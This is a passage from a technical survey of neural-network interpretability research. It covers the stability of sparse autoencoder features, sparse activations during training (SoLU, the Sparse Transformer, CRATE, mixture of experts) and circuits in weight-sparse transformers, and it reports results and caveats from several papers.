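SAE size also matters. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger SAEs. Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with only 4,096 atoms on Pythia-160M, and these SAEs had an average similarity of 0.81.

The two papers also rank the SAE types differently. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs. Song and colleagues favour TopK, based on synthetic data with 16 true atoms in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. The TopK atoms matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.97, against 0.63 for a ReLU SAE. Random atoms would score about 0.6 after the same matching, so the ReLU SAE had learned almost nothing about the true dictionary. But the TopK SAE had the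 correct numbers of total and active atoms, and nobody knows either number for a language model.

Song and colleagues explain the success of TopK with Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem. The theorem suits their synthetic data well, because 2,240 observations with random coefficients, spread evenly over the possible supports, are enough to guarantee uniqueness, and they used 50,000. But it cannot explain the agreement between SAEs trained on real activations. With 4,096 atoms and 40 active, there are about 10⁹⁶ possible supports, too many for any dataset to cover, and reconstruction is never exact.

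### Stable atoms with unstable codes

Two SAEs with the same dictionary can activate different atoms for the same input. Suppose both have the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). For the input (1, 1), one SAE might activate the horizontal and vertical atoms and the other only the diagonal atom, and both would reconstruct the input exactly. Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that for some dictionaries, given any SAE, there is another with the same atoms and the same accuracy that activates different atoms on some inputs.

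Nelson and colleagues' approximate isometry condition guards against this. It requires that, for two randomly chosen inputs, any code that uses only atoms active for at least one of them has nearly the same length as its reconstruction.

If this condition holds, the reconstruction error is small, and the data are varied enough, two runs learn nearly the same dictionary and codes. For every atom, two random inputs must have some chance of sharing only that atom, much as in Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem. The strengths of the active atoms must also vary.

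To bring SAEs closer to these conditions, Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK design in three stages. They first let the codes take either sign by keeping the k entries with the largest absolute values. They then added a penalty for violating the isometry condition and called the result an identifiable SAE (iSAE). Finally, they replaced the single encoding pass with five, each feeding the current code back into the encoder. This lets the atoms compete, as in classical sparse coding.

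On synthetic data with random atoms, the overlap between the active sets of two runs rose from 11% for TopK to 49% with signed codes and 99.7% with all three changes. Overlap here is the number of atoms active in both codes divided by the number active in either. Part of the gain from signed codes comes from how the data were generated, because the true coefficients had both signs.

The results on real activations were mixed. DINOv2 is a vision network.

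| Activations | SAE | Reconstruction error | Similarity of atoms | Overlap of active sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 40% |
| Pythia-160M | Signed TopK | 0.177 | 0.87 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.86 | 53% |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE, five passes | 0.148 | 0.80 | 38% |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.84 | 52% |
| DINOv2 | Signed TopK | 0.235 | 0.86 | 52% |
| DINOv2 | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.85 | 59% |
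| DINOv2 | iSAE, five passes | 0.191 | 0.81 | 36% |

Signed codes helped most on Pythia-160M, where the isometry penalty undid part of the gain. The penalty did help on DINOv2. The five-pass encoder gave the best reconstruction and the least stable codes on both networks, so reconstruction accuracy is a poor guide to stability. Greater stability also did not make human concepts easier to find, since classifiers for known concepts in the Pythia codes were about 91% accurate for all four designs.

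#### Encoder or dictionary?

On the synthetic data, the encoder was the weak point once the codes could be negative. When Nelson and colleagues kept the learned atoms but replaced the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, the overlap of active sets rose from 49% to 91%.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute SAEs' failure on new combinations of features to the learned dictionary. They trained SAEs on some combinations and tested them on others. For instance, the training data might combine feature 2 with feature 1 or 3, while the test data combine features 1 and 3. The SAEs recovered the features poorly in new combinations, and replacing the encoder with a search over the same dictionary atoms did not solve the problem. A search with the true dictionary recovered them almost perfectly.

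These results are compatible if a better encoder helps only once the atoms are nearly right. The results for Nelson and colleagues' original TopK SAEs are consistent with this explanation. Their synthetic dictionaries differed greatly between runs, and a search raised the overlap only from 11% to 17%.

### Absorption and canonical units

Chanin and colleagues identified a failure called feature absorption, in which a specific atom activates in place of a more general one that also applies. Paulo and Belrose recount an example in which an atom for words that start with L may not activate on "lion" because that word has its own atom.

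A sparsity penalty encourages this for the same reason that it favoured the merged atom when two features usually occurred together. When d₁ in that example stands for "starts with L" and d₂ for "lion", d₂ never occurs without d₁. The merged dictionary therefore lowers both the L1 norm and the number of active atoms, no matter how rare the word is.

Hierarchies of concepts can also trap training at a local optimum, according to Tang and colleagues. In their example, one unit responds to border collies and another to all other breeds of dog. Such absorption is probably not the main reason that training runs produce different features, because longer training increases absorption, yet Paulo and Belrose found that it also increased the overlap between SAEs from different runs.

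Researchers also dispute whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning features that are unique, complete and atomic. Leask and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that they do not. A second SAE can split the features of the first into more specific ones. A larger SAE may also replace one feature of a small SAE with several narrower ones. Paulo and Belrose likewise recommend treating SAE features as a useful way to divide up activations, without assuming that the model uses them.

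Song and colleagues reply that this pessimism is premature, because the right design can make features consistent, and features must be consistent before they can be canonical units. Their evidence concerns uniqueness for a dictionary of fixed size, so it does not show which size is right. If concepts form a hierarchy, several sizes may be equally defensible.

### Comparison with neurons

SAE units may still be more useful than the neurons they replace. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared the two in Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model. For each of four parts of speech, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation. The lists overlapped by about 38% for neurons and 18% for an SAE with about 16,000 atoms.

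They also scored, from 0 to 1, how well a unit's activation levels separate different concepts. On texts about 14 topics, the average was 0.41 for neurons, 0.62 for the same SAE and 0.68 for one with about 65,000 atoms. But a unit automatically scores 1 if it is active for only one concept, so a rarely active unit can score high whatever it represents.

A comparison with random atoms would show how much of the improvement comes from learning the dictionary. The earlier results on random dictionaries and random structure suggest that this baseline can be strong.

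Fereidouni and colleagues also tested whether SAE units help remove one concept from the model while preserving the others. Their method weakens a unit only at activation levels typical of the unwanted concept. It was more selective with SAE units than with neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they switched units off completely, SAE units did better in only 19 of 40. The advantage therefore depends on targeting particular activation levels, which would make sense if a unit still responded to several concepts.

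## Sparse activations during training

Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't change the network it is used to explain. Researchers can instead limit the activity of the network's own units during training, so that they don't have to learn a separate dictionary afterwards.

We have reason to expect this to affect the choice of axes. If the next step in a network only multiplies a layer's activations by a matrix, that matrix can undo any rotation of the activations. A function that acts on each unit separately breaks this symmetry. For example, ReLU leaves (1, 0) unchanged, but if we first rotate (1, 0) to (0.71, −0.71), apply ReLU and rotate the result back, we get (0.5, 0.5). The units' directions therefore differ from all others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, call this a privileged basis and point out that it makes alignment between features and units plausible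 but doesn't guarantee it.

### Early experiments

An early large experiment suggested that single units could learn to match human concepts without labels. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a nine-layer sparse autoencoder with 1 billion connections on 10 million unlabelled images from the internet, which took three days on 1,000 machines. The network learned a face detector and became sensitive to cat faces and human bodies. After further training with labels, it assigned images to 22,000 categories with 15.8% accuracy, a relative improvement of 70% on the previous best result. However, the network also pooled and normalised its activations, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of sparsity, and a few striking detectors are weak evidence about the typical unit.

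Elhage and colleagues studied typical units in transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Researchers usually call the hidden units of the feed-forward layers neurons. Elhage and colleagues gave these neurons a new activation function, the softmax linear unit (SoLU):

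SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

Large values suppress small ones, and a pattern spread evenly over many neurons shrinks. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes (3.79, 0, 0, 0), while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues removed this cost by adding a LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation. But the LayerNorm also reverses much of the suppression:

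| Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

After SoLU, the first vector is about seven times as long as the second. After the LayerNorm, both have length 2. Someone inspecting the SoLU activations would therefore see only small activations for the feature spread over two neurons, although the rest of the network receives it as strongly as the other feature.

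Some evidence suggests that trained models exploit this. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Among examples with weak activations, unrelated text was much more common when activations were measured after the LayerNorm than before it. The test was informal and unblinded, but Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU probably makes some features easier to interpret while hiding others.

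They also ran a blinded comparison of models with and without SoLU at five sizes. Evaluators spent one to two minutes on each neuron and marked it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. The evaluators saw 60 neurons from each model, so the difference is about five neurons and could easily be due to chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two 16-layer models, so SoLU did not cause the whole gain.

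Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about this measure. A neuron's strongest activations can all have the same cause while its weaker ones have many, especially if the model's design encourages large activations to be monosemantic.

### The same loss with different units

The loss does not determine how monosemantic a network's neurons are. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) showed this with 512 artificial features, each active 1/64 of the time, so about eight were active at once. A fixed random matrix compressed the features to 64 numbers, and a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons had to recover the features from those numbers. The researchers called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response when the features were presented one at a time.

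Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss with very different neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, and five had two. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases. A negative bias acts as a threshold, so weak interference from other features does not activate the neuron. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started every neuron with a bias of about −1 and let the biases decay slowly towards zero during the first half of training. The networks then became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with about the same loss as before. An L1 penalty on the activations worked about as well at its best strength. On a harder task, which required the absolute values of the features, the negative starting bias was not always enough.

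### The one-hot objection

Bricken and colleagues tried to train language models without superposition, expecting them to be interpretable but less accurate. However, many neurons remained polysemantic even with one-hot activations, where only one neuron fires at a time. A single active neuron cannot combine with others to form overlapping directions, so superposition could not explain the result.

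They attributed it to the training loss. Language models minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token. In their example, four features A, B, C and D are equally common and never occur together, and each determines a different next token. The model has a single neuron, which either fires or stays silent.

If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token with certainty whenever A occurs. The rest of the time, it has to divide its probability equally among the other three tokens, at a cost of ln 3. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has two tokens left to choose from:

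| Neuron fires on | Average cross-entropy | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | 0.5 |
| A or B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.5 |

Mixing two features therefore gives a lower cross-entropy. From this reasoning and their experiments, Bricken and colleagues concluded that models trained on cross-entropy will generally represent many features ambiguously rather than fewer features cleanly. They did not believe that architectural changes could produce a fully monosemantic language model.

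The cross-entropy in the example equals ln 4 minus the entropy of the neuron's activity. It is lowest when the neuron fires half the time, because a yes-or-no signal then carries the most information. A neuron that responds to many rare features carries more information than a neuron for one rare feature, which is almost always silent and so carries little.

Squared error, by contrast, does not depend on how one neuron divides the four features into two groups. If the model cannot distinguish m equally common features, it gives each of their tokens a probability of 1/m, so the squared error is 1 − 1/m. These features occur in m/4 of the cases, so they contribute (m − 1)/4 to the average. Adding the two groups' contributions gives (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5.

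If A is more common than the others, squared error is lower when the neuron fires on A alone. For example, if A occurs 40% of the time and the others 20% each, the squared error is 0.40 when the neuron fires on A alone and 0.47 when it fires on A or B. The cross-entropy is 0.66 in both cases, but if A is even more common, cross-entropy is also lower for the monosemantic neuron. The objection therefore applies mainly to rare features, but most features of language are rare.

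#### Adding more neurons

Mixing helps only when there are too few neurons. Suppose the model has three neurons, at most one of which can fire. If they respond to A, B and C respectively, and none fires for D, the model can identify every feature and the loss is zero. In this case, zero loss requires monosemantic neurons, because the layer has only four possible states and each must represent a different feature.

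A one-hot layer with 512 neurons has only 513 states, far fewer than the number of contexts that a language model has to distinguish. The polysemantic neurons that Bricken and colleagues found are therefore what we would expect from a shortage of neurons, and do not show that a much wider layer would also have them. The results of Jermyn and colleagues also suggest that width matters, although they used squared error. Their more monosemantic networks had a slightly higher loss with 256 to 512 neurons, but a slightly lower loss when there were more neurons than features.

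The three-neuron argument assumes that each neuron is either on or off. A neuron with graded output could instead take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the four features. If the model gives token i, numbered from 0 to 3, the score 10(ih − i²/2), where h is the neuron's value, the correct token always scores highest. The average cross-entropy is then only about 0.01, even though the model's only neuron responds to three features. This code would fail if the strength of each feature varied widely, but it shows that low loss and one-hot activity do not guarantee monosemantic neurons when outputs are graded.

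### When several features occur together

Real text has many features at once, so a limit on active units can also make units scarce. Suppose each input has one of four colours and one of four shapes, all 16 combinations are equally common, and the model has to predict both. The units are again either on or off:

| Units | Maximum active | What the units represent | Total cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
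| 4 | 1 | One colour each | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| 8 | 1 | One colour with either of two shapes | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| 16 | 1 | One combination each | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | One colour or one shape each | 0 |

If only one unit can be active at a time, a wider layer lowers the loss by learning units for combinations such as "red square". A person could easily name such a unit, but it would combine two factors of the data, colour and shape. Units for separate colours and shapes can reach zero loss only if two can be active at once. Even then, a layer with 16 units could reach zero loss with one unit for each combination.

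Too strict a limit on the number of active units favours units that represent combinations of features, while a loose limit allows many different codes. The best limit depends on how many features occur together, and nobody knows that number for natural language.

Jermyn and colleagues varied how many features were active at once in their toy data. The neurons started to become more polysemantic at about 16 active features, and almost no monosemantic neurons remained at about 128. The bottleneck was the compression to 64 numbers, since the researchers did not limit how many neurons could fire.

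The calculations in these small examples are exact, but the evidence for language models is empirical. None of the experiments below is accompanied by a proof that training will align units with concepts.

### The Sparse Transformer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, combined a strict limit on activity with much wider layers. In their model, each feed-forward layer computes

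V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x)),

where TopK keeps the K largest activations, as in a TopK sparse autoencoder. The output is therefore a weighted sum of exactly K columns of V_out (or fewer, if ReLU leaves fewer than K positive values). The autoencoder assumes the same form, but here the model itself uses the sparse code to make its predictions.

All the models have five layers, and their feed-forward layers take in and output vectors of 256 numbers. Korznikov and colleagues varied the number of neurons per layer from 256 to 16,384 and set K to 8, 16, 32 or 64, or removed the limit. They trained the resulting 35 models on about 4.9 billion tokens of TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. During training, they regularly reset neurons that almost never fired.

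#### Width against sparsity

They summarised the final loss of the models with a fitted formula,

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015),

where M is the number of neurons divided by 256. The formula accounts for 94% of the variance in loss between the models. Doubling the width lowers the predicted loss by about 2.6%, and doubling the number of active neurons lowers it by about 1%. Reducing K from 64 to 8 therefore takes about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss constant.

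That figure compares sparse models with one another, and matching a dense model takes a larger increase in neurons. Korznikov and colleagues used a model with 8,192 neurons per layer, 8 of them active, in their main experiments. A dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer reached the same loss.

Extreme settings also waste neurons. In the main model, 3.5% of neurons were dead, but with 16,384 neurons and the same K, the share rose to 22.9%. The fitted formula comes from small models on one simple data set, so it may not hold for larger models.

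#### Interpretability scores

To score the neurons, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 100 from each model. The language model GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from the passages that activated it most strongly. It then used the description to predict which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing gives a score of 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
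|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, K = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The comparison at equal width is the most informative because it shows that width alone does not explain the improvement. The comparison at equal loss rules out the possibility that the sparse neurons are clearer only because the model predicts text less accurately.

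The researchers also looked for small groups of neurons that could reproduce a prediction. For a story in which hungry Jack looks for something to eat, 11 neurons reproduced 95% of the full model's probability for the word "eat". Removing those 11 reduced the probability to a fifth of its original value. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reach 95%.

These results contradict a broad reading of the one-hot objection, since a language model trained on cross-entropy can have neurons that are mostly easy to describe. But they do not show that every neuron is monosemantic. The scoring test favoured strong activations when selecting active passages, so it could have missed weak responses to unrelated features, as in the SoLU experiments.

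Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their models' neurons mostly represent syntactic patterns, characters' states and simple story conventions, and that abstract reasoning and world knowledge are beyond models of this size. All 35 models share one random seed, so we cannot tell from the scores whether another training run would produce the same neurons. The researchers also used the model to test sparse autoencoders and to study how compression mixes features.

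### Layers that perform sparse coding

In the Sparse Transformer, one pass through V_in determines which neurons fire. Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, instead built the competition of classical sparse coding into each layer. Their model, CRATE, replaces the feed-forward layer with two steps of

a ← ReLU(a − ηDᵀ(Da − z) − ηλ),

starting from a = 0. Here z is the layer's input, a its code, D a learned dictionary, η the step size and λ the strength of the sparsity penalty. The first step resembles the encoder of a sparse autoencoder. The second makes similar atoms compete, as in the inner loop of Olshausen and Field.

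Bai and Ma call the model "white-box" because an explicit mathematical objective that includes sparsity motivates the form of each layer. However, they trained it only to predict the next token, and the derivation does not prove that the learned atoms match concepts.

They compared CRATE with GPT-2 models of the same depth. One language model described each neuron, and a second predicted the neuron's activations from the description. The scores measure how well the predictions correlated with the real activations. The first test includes the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, the second uses only random passages, and the third uses shorter passages.

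| Layers | Strongest and random passages: CRATE / GPT-2 | Random passages only: CRATE / GPT-2 | Short passages: CRATE / GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 6 | 8.0 / 5.4 | 6.4 / 3.1 | 10.4 / 8.5 |
| 12 | 6.8 / 6.3 | 5.1 / 2.7 | 8.9 / 8.7 |

The 103% improvement that Bai and Ma highlight comes from one test at one model size. With a single layer, CRATE scored worse than GPT-2, and with 12 layers it was clearly better only on random passages. That advantage is still useful evidence because random passages test whether a neuron stays inactive when its description does not apply, which tests that use only the strongest activations cannot detect.

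CRATE also predicted text less accurately than GPT-2. At 12 layers, it had about two thirds as many parameters, which could explain part of the gap.

### Larger language models

#### A limit on the running state

Korznikov and colleagues made only the feed-forward neurons sparse. In *TopK Language Models* (2025), Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues applied TopK to the hidden state that each layer passes to the next. They trained models with up to 24 layers on 20 billion tokens and kept 64 of 1,024 or 2,048 values active in all but the last two layers. To make training easier, they introduced the limit gradually over the first fifth of training.

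Limiting activity made the models substantially worse. For the largest models, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 9.33 without the limit to 11.63 with it. Accuracy fell from 64% to 33% on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and from 37% to 28% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Takahashi and colleagues describe the differences as just a few points, but these two drops in accuracy are larger than that. The losses are unsurprising if units are scarce, because these models restricted activity without the Sparse Transformer's large increase in width.

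Takahashi and colleagues offered as evidence of interpretability the entropy of each unit's activity over the vocabulary, which measures how widely that activity spreads. The entropy was about 9.4 in the early layers of the ordinary model and between 6 and 7 in the sparse ones. But sparsity alone can produce this drop. A unit that responded equally to an arbitrary 3% of the 32,000 tokens would score about 6.9, and 3% is roughly the share of units active at once in the wider models.

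Changing single units provides better evidence. When the researchers raised the activation of a unit that responded to words about work, a story beginning "Once upon a time" turned to power plants, engines and challenging projects. This shows that the unit affects the model's output. During training, the unit first responded to "work" only in the lower layers, and later in nearly all of them. The researchers selected such units for their narrow responses, so these examples do not show how common such units are.

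#### Sparse experts

A mixture-of-experts model has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The rest are inactive, but the model adds the selected experts' outputs together, so these experts can all affect the same units.

*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters. In its design, each of 768 experts writes to its own output coordinate. The router selects 38 experts for each token, so at most 38 of the 768 coordinates receive a value.

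The first experiment used artificial data in which one of 32 hidden causes produced each example. Ordinary and modified mixture-of-experts models predicted the data equally well, and in both, the choice of experts contained most of the information about the cause. But individual output coordinates matched single causes more closely in the modified model. Sparse routing had separated the causes, and adding the experts' outputs had mixed them again. The experiment did not test the harder case of several causes at once.

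Mankash and colleagues then trained 19-layer language models on 10 billion tokens of scientific text and code. A language model described each coordinate from the 20 passages that activated it most strongly, then judged how well the description fitted the next 20. To correct for vague descriptions, the researchers also tested a description taken from another coordinate. A score of 0 means the coordinate's own description fits no better than the other one, and 1 means it fits perfectly.

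| Model | Score | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.375 | 2.452 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.268 | 2.22 |
| Separate output coordinates | 0.523 | 2.417 |

The modified model scored highest and predicted text slightly better than a dense model that used about the same computation per token, but it had more than twice as many parameters. The ordinary mixture of experts had the least interpretable coordinates but predicted text best, so separating the outputs removed much of the usual benefit of experts. The scores come from one trained model of each type and again cover only strong activations.

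*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are less polysemantic than neurons in dense ones. The low score in the table doesn't contradict this, because Mankash and colleagues scored the sum of the experts' outputs rather than the neurons inside the experts. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) uses sparse experts to build layers that are both wide and sparsely active. In the toy models of *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025), experts that represented more features monosemantically were generally active on fewer inputs, but were active much more often when those features were present.

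#### Does monosemanticity decline with scale?

These later models are all much smaller than the largest SoLU model, which had 50 billion parameters and showed the smallest benefit from SoLU. Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, argue that monosemantic neurons may even hinder larger models. They measured how strongly neurons respond to particular categories of text in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found weaker responses in larger models. They also report that their method for suppressing monosemantic neurons during training is effective in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

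The decline with model size depends on the categories used. One test used text in nine languages and scored each neuron by how far its average activation for one language departed from its overall average. If the languages are equally common, a neuron that takes one value on all German text and another on everything else scores 8. A neuron that responds only to a topic equally common in all nine languages scores 1. Lower scores in larger models could therefore mean that their neurons are more polysemantic, or that they represent features that span the chosen categories.

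## Sparse weights during training

In the models of the previous section, few units are active for any one input, but each unit can still connect to every unit in the next layer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the connections instead. In the sparsest transformers they trained at OpenAI, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

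### Why few connections favour single units

All the layers of a transformer read from and add to one shared vector, the residual stream, whose entries are called channels. If a concept occupies one channel, a neuron needs only one nonzero weight to read it. If the concept is spread over ten channels that also carry other concepts, a neuron generally needs ten nonzero weights to read that concept alone. Writing the concept to the stream also takes more weights. When the total number of nonzero weights is fixed, a network that spreads its concepts out has fewer left for everything else.

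Lachapelle and colleagues used the same argument for tasks that each depend on a few factors, and here neurons take the place of tasks. The argument also has the same weakness, because if most neurons use two concepts only in one fixed combination, storing that combination in a single channel takes the fewest weights.

### Training with a shrinking number of weights

Gao and colleagues trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest entries of each weight matrix by absolute value and set the rest to zero. For example, if they keep two entries of a matrix containing 0.9, −0.4, 0.05 and 0.02, the entries become 0.9, −0.4, 0 and 0. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough.

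Training starts with a dense network, and the number of nonzero weights allowed falls steadily over the first half of training. Reducing it gradually helped the optimiser substantially. The limit applies to every matrix, including the embeddings that represent the input tokens, except for a dense table of how likely each token is to follow another. This table is kept dense so that the sparse weights don't have to store these frequencies.

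The models also have mildly sparse activations, with a quarter of the values nonzero at most of the points in each layer. A stricter limit on activations gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Sparser weights also raised the kurtosis of the residual stream, which means its activity became sparser even without a direct limit.

### Smaller circuits

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks to measure interpretability. In each, the model must choose between two continuations of some code. One task requires closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and another requires tracking whether a variable holds a set or a string.

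They searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each task. A circuit's nodes include neurons and the points where a layer reads or writes a channel, and its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. They selected which nodes to keep by minimising the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept, and replaced each deleted node's activation with its average over the training data. The remaining circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct answer.

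Circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Deleting a circuit from the sparse model severely harmed the model's performance on that circuit's task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Counting edges favours sparse models to some extent. In a dense model, ten channels and ten neurons have 100 edges between them, however simple the computation, whereas a sparse model might have only a few. A later replication counted nodes instead. Sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of its three tasks, but only some of them did on the third.

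Making the weights sparser while keeping the model's total size fixed gave smaller circuits but less accurate predictions. Enlarging the model without adding nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions more accurate. If a model has twice as many neurons and channels but the same number of nonzero weights, each neuron has half as many connections on average, and there are many more ways to arrange the connections. Longer training also improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

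### How one circuit closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on an attention head, which copies information from earlier positions in the text. Each earlier position has a key, which determines how much attention it receives, and a value, which is the information copied. The circuit works as follows:

1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
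2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as the key, so it attends to the opening mark. It uses the other neuron's signal as the value and copies it to the end of the string.
3. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), single and double quotation marks start out in separate channels. The two neurons therefore compute roughly the sum and the difference of these channels. The sum and difference save connections here, although they were the wrong answer for two voices in a room, because the key depends only on whether there is a mark and the value only on which kind it is. With separate channels, the key and the value would each need connections to both. The best axes for a network thus depend on what it computes,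 even when other axes would be easy for a person to name.

The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. The other 32 could serve different purposes. When Gao and colleagues checked the nodes on all kinds of training text, some, but not all, had exactly one meaning. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models.

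A unit in the Python model can have one meaning when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a neuron, shown in a public viewer for the model, whose strongest positive activations are on the keyword "for" and whose strongest negative activations are on the function "sorted". Lin, Chanin and Hanna caution that the release is not yet fully validated.

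### Do the circuits describe the full model?

A circuit that can perform a task on its own does not necessarily work the same way as the full model. In early 2026, a researcher repeated the training and pruning on short stories and found evidence of this problem.

In one task, the model had to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. The researcher then replaced the correct answers with nonsense, requiring "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The nonsense task was harder, since the real one needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss. But pruning should not have found any circuit for a rule that the model had never learned.

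Choosing nodes is itself a powerful form of learning. There are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000, so some choices may perform a task by chance. Deleting nodes also shrinks the activations, and the final normalisation layer scales them back up, which can turn a slight preference for the right answer into a strong one. When the researcher fixed the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger.

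Some nodes also changed meaning. One node responded to men's names in the full model and to women's names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned model. Another classified sentences as questions only after pruning.

Another test used sentences such as "when Peter fell, Maria helped him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. The researcher pruned using only pairs of opposite gender, for which a circuit can use the first person's gender or choose the opposite of the second person's. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases, so these circuits did not follow the same rule as the full model.

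The researcher concluded that the pruning method was flawed, but that the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training itself is promising. The researcher had also replaced deleted nodes with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues had used averages. The researcher later suspected that averages would have given more faithful circuits, though the pronoun task would have needed about 100 more nodes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would fail a stricter test, in which deleted nodes take values from other inputs instead of a constant.

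#### Predicting new mistakes

A better check is to use a circuit to predict something new about the unpruned model. Gao and colleagues did this with a circuit that determines whether the model closes one or two levels of a nested list. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all preceding tokens, and a later head compares the average with a threshold.

This method should fail on long lists. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The unpruned model made this mistake. It also closed too many brackets when an earlier comment contained an unmatched bracket, as expected from the circuit. These successful predictions are stronger evidence for the circuit than its size or its accuracy on the original task.

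Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This may be because they use a similar circuit, but small models could fail on long lists for other reasons.

#### Different circuits for the same behaviour

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) argue that different circuits can preserve the same behaviour. They trained dense and sparse transformers to predict steps in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They grouped the connections in each circuit by layer and type, and compared the ten highest-scoring groups from a dense model with the ten from a model that had 75% of its weights set to zero. Of the groups on either list, 16% were on both, about the same as for random selections that took the scores into account.

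Many attention heads had equal scores, and when Sheng and Fu broke these ties at random, the overlap in heads was only 3%. It had been 67% when the software broke ties by the heads' order in the network. These results do not prove that the models compute differently, since several circuits may explain the same behaviour. The sparse model also had a much larger share of nonzero weights than those of Gao and colleagues.

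### Single weights on all kinds of text

A circuit explains what a weight contributes to one task, but the weight may also matter in other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore looked for a short description of when a weight matters across ordinary text.

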